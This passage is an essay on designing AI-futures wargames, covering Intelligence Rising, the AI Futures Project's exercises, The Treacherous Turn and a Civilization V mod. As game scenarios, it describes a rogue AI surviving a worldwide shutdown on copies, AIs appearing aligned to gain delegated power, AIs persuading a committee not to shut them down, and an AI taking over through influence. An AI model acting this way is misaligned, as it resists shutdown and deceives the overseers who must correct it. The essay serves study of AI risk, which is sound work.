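| Let players slow AI down by agreement | What it takes to get a deal and keep it | Whoever is ahead might be willing to stop |
| Include several AIs with unequal shares of compute | Who allies with whom, and who controls the machines | No AI is so far ahead that the others don't matter |

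### Ending the game there

Stopping at superintelligence is the easiest rule to run. CSER used it in a mod (an unofficial add-on) for the strategy video game Civilization V. Shahar Avin, one of the designers of Intelligence Rising, managed the project. AI brings some benefits at first, and a player who develops superintelligence gains mastery of science. But uncontrolled AI research fills a risk counter, and once it is full, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and the player loses immediately. The mod affects only the late game, so its creators suggest starting in the modern era, according to PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod*.

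A counter makes the trade-off between speed and safety easy to grasp, but if players can see it, they know exactly how much risk they can take. Suppose the limit is 100 points and each turn of uncontrolled research adds 12. A player can race safely for eight turns and switch to safety research in the ninth. No real laboratory has that information. If the designer secretly drew the limit from a range of 60 to 140, any turn of racing after the fifth could exceed it.

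Intelligence Rising instead ends with a roll. Each team that deploys a final technology rolls for its safety, and the facilitator then narrates what follows. In almost all the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about AI safety and those playing companies had spent much of the game telling others how important it was.

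The rule that ends the game probably explains some of this striking result. Suppose a team's system has a 70% chance of being safe, and another turn of safety work would raise that to 90%. If there is a 30% chance that a rival deploys first and wins, waiting gives the team a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% chance of victory, compared with 70% for deploying now. Waiting is better only if the chance of losing the race is below about 22%. A team that waits on the last turn cannot win, because it has no later chance to deploy.

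A team that cared only about the fate of the world would wait. If its rival deployed a system with a 70% chance of being safe, the world would be no worse off than if the team had deployed its own, provided the team kept its system switched off. If the rival also held back, the world would be better off. So the players behaved like people trying to win. Real executives may do the same, but we can't tell from the game how much of the players' behaviour came from its victory conditions.

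Facilitators can roll a die after each late turn to decide whether another follows, so that no team knows it is on the last one. They can also drop individual victories. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* argues that conventional win conditions, such as being the first player to reach a certain score, don't make sense in a game that simulates a future with superintelligence.

The ending also affects the team in second place. In quite a few games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the runner-up launch an attack to stop the leader from deploying. A team about to lose everything has little reason to hold back, and because the game has no turn after deployment, it doesn't have to live with the consequences of a war. The facilitators still came away much more worried about a military conflict over AI, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may feel that its existence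 is at stake.

They concluded that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects each state's autonomy no matter who gets the technology first. They then asked what would stop the winner from breaking it. Players can't answer that question if the game ends at deployment, because they never play the turn in which the winner keeps or breaks the agreement.

### Letting someone play the AI

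In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player plays the AI and can bargain, refuse orders or pursue plans of the AI's own. A dice roll at the start decides what the AI values. Adler's roll gave his AI values that were bad for humanity. The AI wasn't evil, but it was supposed to put its own preservation ahead of doing right by people if it had to choose.

Zvi Mowshowitz played an earlier version in November 2024 and described it in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. He played Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, until Altman lost a power struggle over a combined American project on a die roll, and then he had to play Elon Musk. The game ended well, but only because the AI had ended up, by a roll of the dice, with something very close to true morality. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to have worked, and that misaligned AIs (ones whose goals differ from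 what people intended) would presumably have prevented a stricter one.

By that point the players had handed most decisions to the AIs. Each player expected to lose if others delegated and they did not, so the AIs only had to appear helpful and aligned and didn't need to manipulate anyone. This is one of the more useful observations from these games because it doesn't depend on a person successfully imitating a superintelligence. It does depend on the players being in a race, since they would have less reason to delegate if they could see that their rivals were holding back.

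How often such games end well depends heavily on the odds of rolling an aligned AI. Suppose players get a good ending in 80% of games with an aligned AI and 20% of games with a misaligned one. If a third of the rolls produce an aligned AI, 40% of all games end well. If two-thirds do, 60% end well, even with the same quality of play. Organisers should therefore report results separately for games with aligned and misaligned AIs, and state the odds of rolling each.

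The designer also has to decide whether safety work changes the roll. If a roll before play permanently fixes the AI's goals, players who work on alignment will learn that it was a waste of time. A better rule is to roll whenever a team trains a new AI and to improve the odds for each turn the team spent on safety.

Rolling for each new AI also shows a danger specific to recursive self-improvement, that every generation is another chance for something to go wrong. If each has a 30% chance of turning out misaligned, only 17% of teams get through five generations without a failure, compared with 77% if the chance is 5%. An explosion can fit five generations into one turn, so rolling once per turn instead of once per generation makes a fast takeoff look much safer. But the rolls may not be independent, because an aligned AI could help align its successor. The designer can represent this by making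 each success improve the odds on the next roll.

### The Treacherous Turn

In The Treacherous Turn, a role-playing game from 2023, the players jointly control a single misaligned AI in the modern world, and the facilitator, called the Game Master, plays the people who oppose it. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* recommends the game as a way to think through AI safety from the AI's point of view. The game began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and its makers put fun first because they thought a dull game would be no use to anyone.

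The rules restrict the AI's growth in three ways. The AI has a limited supply of compute points to spend on computational actions. Those actions take time, and in long mode, the slower style of play, the group follows them turn by turn. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool*, upgrades and insights belong to particular specialisations, and each player typically controls one. The AI can therefore become very good at one thing and remain poor at another. In the introductory scenario described in The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads*, the AI starts in confinement with skills in physical, agentic and epistemic theory but no digital theory, although many of the obstacles are digital.

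Giving the AI uneven skills, instead of a single capability score, is a good way to avoid an AI that can do anything. Players have to work around what it can't do yet, and the Game Master has definite limits to base rulings on.

Whether a compute budget produces an explosion depends on how many points each upgrade requires. In an invented example, the AI gets 6 points a turn, and each upgrade requires 12 points and adds 2 points a turn. If the AI spends its points on nothing else, the first four upgrades take 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1 turns, so progress speeds up. If everything else stays the same but each upgrade requires 6 more points than the last, they take 2, 2.25, 2.4 and 2.5 turns, and progress slows.

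A budget also forces the AI to choose between improving itself and acting on the world. If it spends half its points on action, every upgrade takes twice as long. This choice is realistic, but formulas for C tend to hide it. Designers could include it in an ordinary exercise by giving whoever plays the AI a fixed number of points per turn.

The game teaches less about governments and companies, because the Game Master plays all of them. If they react slowly, that reflects the Game Master's opinion of how people would behave.

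### Judging the result instead of the plan

Whoever plays the AI will eventually need plans that no person could devise. Adler saw before he started that his AI should quickly become smarter than he was, so his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. If the facilitator judges the plans, the AI never becomes cleverer than the person playing it.

The facilitator can judge the result the AI wants instead. Someone who plays chess against a world champion can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. In the same way, the AI's player names a goal and a deadline, and the facilitator rules on whether an AI with that capability and those resources would achieve it:

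1. The player writes down the result, such as "a chip design twice as efficient, by the end of this turn".
2. The facilitator lists what the result needs besides intelligence, such as machines, materials, time or somebody's signature.
3. If the AI lacks any of these and can't get them in time, the attempt fails or takes longer, however high its C is.
4. Otherwise the facilitator sets the odds, based on how far the AI is ahead of whoever opposes it, and somebody rolls.

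A superintelligence would probably succeed at the chip design, which takes mostly thought. Making a million chips by the end of the month would require factories, which thought alone can't supply in time.

The designer might give the AI a 50% chance of success when it has no lead, and halve the chance of failure for each point of C by which it leads its strongest opponent. The AI then succeeds 75% of the time with a lead of one point and 94% with a lead of three. These figures are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance stops the facilitator from changing the standard halfway through a session. The player's own plan can serve as a minimum. If a person has thought of a plan that would work 60% of the time, a superintelligence should have at least a 60% chance.

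This option lets players find out which preparations still help when they can't predict the opponent's moves. Its weakness is that "the AI would think of something" can justify any outcome. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players shut down AI worldwide. Unplugging every server took a few months, and by then the AI had copies on a few computers elsewhere. The group largely agreed afterwards that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody, through hacking, social engineering or something no one would ever think of, and they counted the game as a loss.

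They may have been right, but they didn't play out that part. Running on only a few computers should have weakened the AI greatly. If it had needed 100,000 chips before and now had 100, it could do only a thousandth as much thinking, assuming it could run on them at all. Under the procedure above, the facilitator would have asked what the AI needed to recover and how long that would take, and the players could have spent those months looking for it.

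The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, which is a mistake the rule does capture. If the rogue AI's strongest opponent is a person with no AI help, its lead is as large as it can be.

### Keeping the delays that thought can't remove

An AI can design a factory in an afternoon, but building it still takes time. Keeping such physical delays in the game gives the other players time to act and something to compete over. After the explosion, the facilitator may as well stop tracking C closely and track chips, factories and electricity instead.

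Thomas Kwa, who ran METR's exercise about working with future AI, also played in two of the AI Futures Project's games. In one, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan, which makes more new chips than anywhere else, even more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 3 a month. If strikes destroy 80 units, Taiwan's monthly production rises from 3% of the world's stock to 15%, and within seven months Taiwan has made more chips than survived the strikes. Kwa pointed out that a peaceful invention could have the same effect, if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new kind of chip.

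Compute has a similar effect in Intelligence Rising. In about a third of the most recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, the Chinese military invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly because of compute. Players fought over compute so often that the designers added a separate rule for it, at a participant's request.

Institutions can also cause delays. When the American government tries to nationalise an AI company in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator may require extra rolls, one for opposition in Congress and another for the company's legal challenges. If each had a 60% chance of success, the government would pass both only 36% of the time and would need almost three turns on average. The Chinese government usually faces no such obstacle, which often gives it an advantage. A superintelligence might help American officials win their court case, but they would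 still need a hearing unless the players decided to suspend the law.

Delays can build a slow takeoff into the game without anyone stating that assumption. If every factory takes three years to build and nothing shortens that, an AI of any capability will have little physical effect in a two-year game. But AI-run factories could build more factories, so the designer needs a doubling time for industry as well as a growth rule for software. If the number of automated factories doubles every year, there are four times as many after two years. If it doubles every three months, there are 256 times as many, and if it doubles every month, there are almost 17 million times as many, which is hardly a delay at all. Informed people disagree about the doubling time, so the organisers should print the one they chose next to the growth rule.

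### Slowing down by agreement

Players can also keep the game going by agreeing to delay the explosion. Kwa's two games suggest that whether this works depends a lot on who proposes it.

The earlier game resembled Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. The American government in the game was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and humans won easily.

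In the later game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Everyone else acted roughly as the organisers expected them to behave in reality, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributed the difference to what each country could offer. The United States had more compute and international influence. If talks failed, it could win the race while accepting some risk of an AI takeover, so China was glad to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", where China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about takeover.

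Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively by pushing for a deal early on, and wants to try the scenario again. Kwa noted that play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

The explanation is plausible, but two games can't establish it. If humans and AIs were equally likely to win in either scenario, there would still be a one-in-four chance of this result. The games also differed in ways besides which government was worried. The organisers had made the American government unusually competent in the game that humans won, and the AI drew its goals from a range of possibilities in each game. To isolate the effect of leverage, the organisers would have to keep the AI's goals the same, give both governments equally capable players, and repeat each version several times.

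In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that China usually had more success at coordinating safe development at home, because it could nationalise its companies. This is compatible with Kwa's account, since a government can control its own companies without being able to influence anyone else's. But part of China's success comes from the rule that makes nationalisation harder for the American government.

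The game also needs a rule for cheating on agreements. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator can secretly ask each party to a treaty whether it will comply or try to defect, and cheating is harder if the teams put more work into verification. Few games had such an agreement, but in those that did, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected.

The growth rule can be used to work out how long a pause delays the explosion if one laboratory cheats. Suppose m doubles with each point, and all the players agree to stop at C = 3, where m is 8. Without the pause, the explosion would come in about nine weeks. One laboratory secretly continues with a tenth of its compute, which lowers its m to 0.8 if research slows in proportion. It reaches C = 3.5 after six months, 4.2 after a year and 5.6 after eighteen months, and the explosion comes after almost 22 months. That is ten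 times as long as without the pause, but the cheating laboratory is now ahead of all the others. If inspectors visit every six months and have an even chance of finding the project each time, they miss it on all three visits in one game out of eight.

The players then have to decide whether to spend money on better inspections, safety research or preparing for somebody to cheat. A facilitator who rules that a treaty stops AI progress, or that treaties always fail, removes that decision.

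### Several AIs with unequal compute

If there is only one superintelligence, everyone else can only watch, but several can check one another. The people who control their computers then matter too, because each AI needs hardware to run on.

Kwa's "Optimal China" game worked this way. One of the organisers said the AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up 20% of the world's AI population at first and a bit more than half at one point. They had essentially the same system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), so they worked as a bloc. The five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. Smaller groups could cause trouble and raise the alarm but had no significant power.

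AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. When a power struggle broke out inside an American laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the prompt. That gave human players a decisive part in the game even though the AI was already more capable than they were.

One reader objected that this was too simple because, if people give their AIs different instructions, the world will contain millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. The organiser answered that the game did contain many goals but that compute was very unevenly distributed, so one to four blocs were a reasonable approximation. That is a fair answer for a game in which the companies keep their best models to themselves. When the public got access to the best models in one phase of play, the public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, though they might have if there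 had been a pause.

A simple rule gives each bloc influence in proportion to its compute. If the leader has 50% of the compute and a coalition of other blocs has 40%, the leader wins a contest between them five times in nine. The rule resembles Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that aligned AIs can use any strategy a misaligned AI can, so the outcome of a struggle between them depends on their resources.

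The rule works only if the AIs are about equally capable. On the earlier figures for software progress, one point of C makes software about 6.4 times as efficient. An AI with a one-point lead and 10% of the world's compute can therefore do as much work as a less advanced one with 64%. The facilitator should multiply each bloc's share of compute by 6.4 once for each point of its lead before comparing blocs. With a three-point lead, 1% of the compute does more work than everyone else's combined, which returns the game to a single superintelligence.

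Including unequal AIs in the game lets players practise forming alliances and deciding who may use which model. But this assumes that at least some of the AIs will side with people. If they all share the same flaw, or find it easier to bargain with each other than with humans, adding more AIs won't help.

### Does a human player make the AI too weak?

Sceptics argue that a game in which a human plays the AI can teach us little about superintelligence, because the player is tired by the third hour, knows nothing about chip design, and can attend only one of six negotiations at a time. Mowshowitz thought the AIs were the most challenging role in the game.

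Judging the result instead of the plan means the player doesn't have to devise a plan as clever as the AI's, but they still have to think of the right goal. Several people can share the role, as in The Treacherous Turn, and the facilitator can stop the clock while they confer, so that an hour of discussion can represent a minute of the AI's time.

One reader of Mowshowitz's account suggested having AIs play the AIs, which researchers had already tried. *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (Griffin and Riggs, 2024) describes an online game in which six people played social, national and economic powers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played ADA, a recently escaped AI. A human operator passed messages between GPT-4 and the six players, who didn't know that an AI was playing ADA. Griffin and Riggs judged GPT-4's play confident and competent.

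It was a single game, but today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably play better. A model can also hold six negotiations at once, which removes one of the human player's worst handicaps. However, the players in a matrix game argue over whether each action would work, and an umpire adjusts the dice roll to reflect their arguments. The AI's success therefore depends partly on how well it argues, which is a different skill from carrying out its proposals.

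*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames that use language models should not inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. It warns of opaque rulings, escalation caused by the adjudicator, and a failure of strategic imagination. The last matters most here, because a model that lacks imagination would understate a superintelligence just as a person does. Organisers can reduce the danger from opaque rulings by having a human facilitator decide what happens and using a model only to play the AI or to suggest goals to the human who plays it. They should avoid having the same model play the AI and judge its success.

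None of this makes the person playing the AI superhuman, so a human victory, as in Kwa's American-led pause, is weak evidence about whether people could beat a real superintelligence. A human defeat is more informative, because a more capable opponent would presumably have won too, provided the facilitator's rulings were fair.

### Do generous rulings make it too strong?

Facilitators who know that the player understates the AI's abilities may compensate by letting everything the AI tries succeed. They are most likely to go too far with persuasion, because it is easy to see that an AI has no factory but hard to identify what would stop it from talking a president into something.

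In Kwa's game, an AI could effectively take over the world early on, when it was very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Once AIs passed a certain level of capability, everyone who mattered needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their goals. Even a safe AI that followed its developer's written rules could become dangerous, because people under its influence could rewrite those rules to suit it. Kwa wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises.

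Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think humans are already near the limit of persuasive ability. An AI could start from the methods of the best human persuaders, notice every signal the listener gives, rehearse the conversation against simulated people and never lose its temper. This is a good reason to expect AIs to become better persuaders than any person. It doesn't show how much better they would be at persuading a listener with a strong interest in refusing, or when they would get that good. He added that the timing made a big difference in his own game.

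Disagreements about how persuasive an AI is can decide a whole session. Suppose a committee of nine will shut the AI down unless five members vote to keep it running. If the AI has a 30% chance of convincing each member, it stays on 10% of the time. At 50% it stays on half the time, and at 70% it stays on 90% of the time. One reasonable facilitator could easily pick 30% and another 70%. The calculation also treats the members as independent, which they won't be if they all consult the same AI. If that AI convinces either all of them or none, a committee offers no more protection than a single official.

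The organisers can treat persuasion as a separate skill and draw its level before play, perhaps from "as good as a skilled lobbyist", "as good as the best person who ever lived" and "far better than anyone". If the AI takes over only at the highest level, the organisers should report that condition with the result. The facilitator should also ask whether the AI can reach its target, how long it has to persuade them, and who is arguing the other side.

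When an AI persuades a player's character, the facilitator can hand the player a card with a new belief, such as "You now think the inspection can safely wait a month", and let the player decide what to do about it. A president who believes this may still order the inspection because the Senate is watching. Announcing "the AI convinces you" takes that decision away from the player, while relying on another person's speech to convince the player makes persuasion too weak. In the debrief, players can say which cards they found impossible to believe, and the facilitator can lower the odds that similar persuasion succeeds in the next session.
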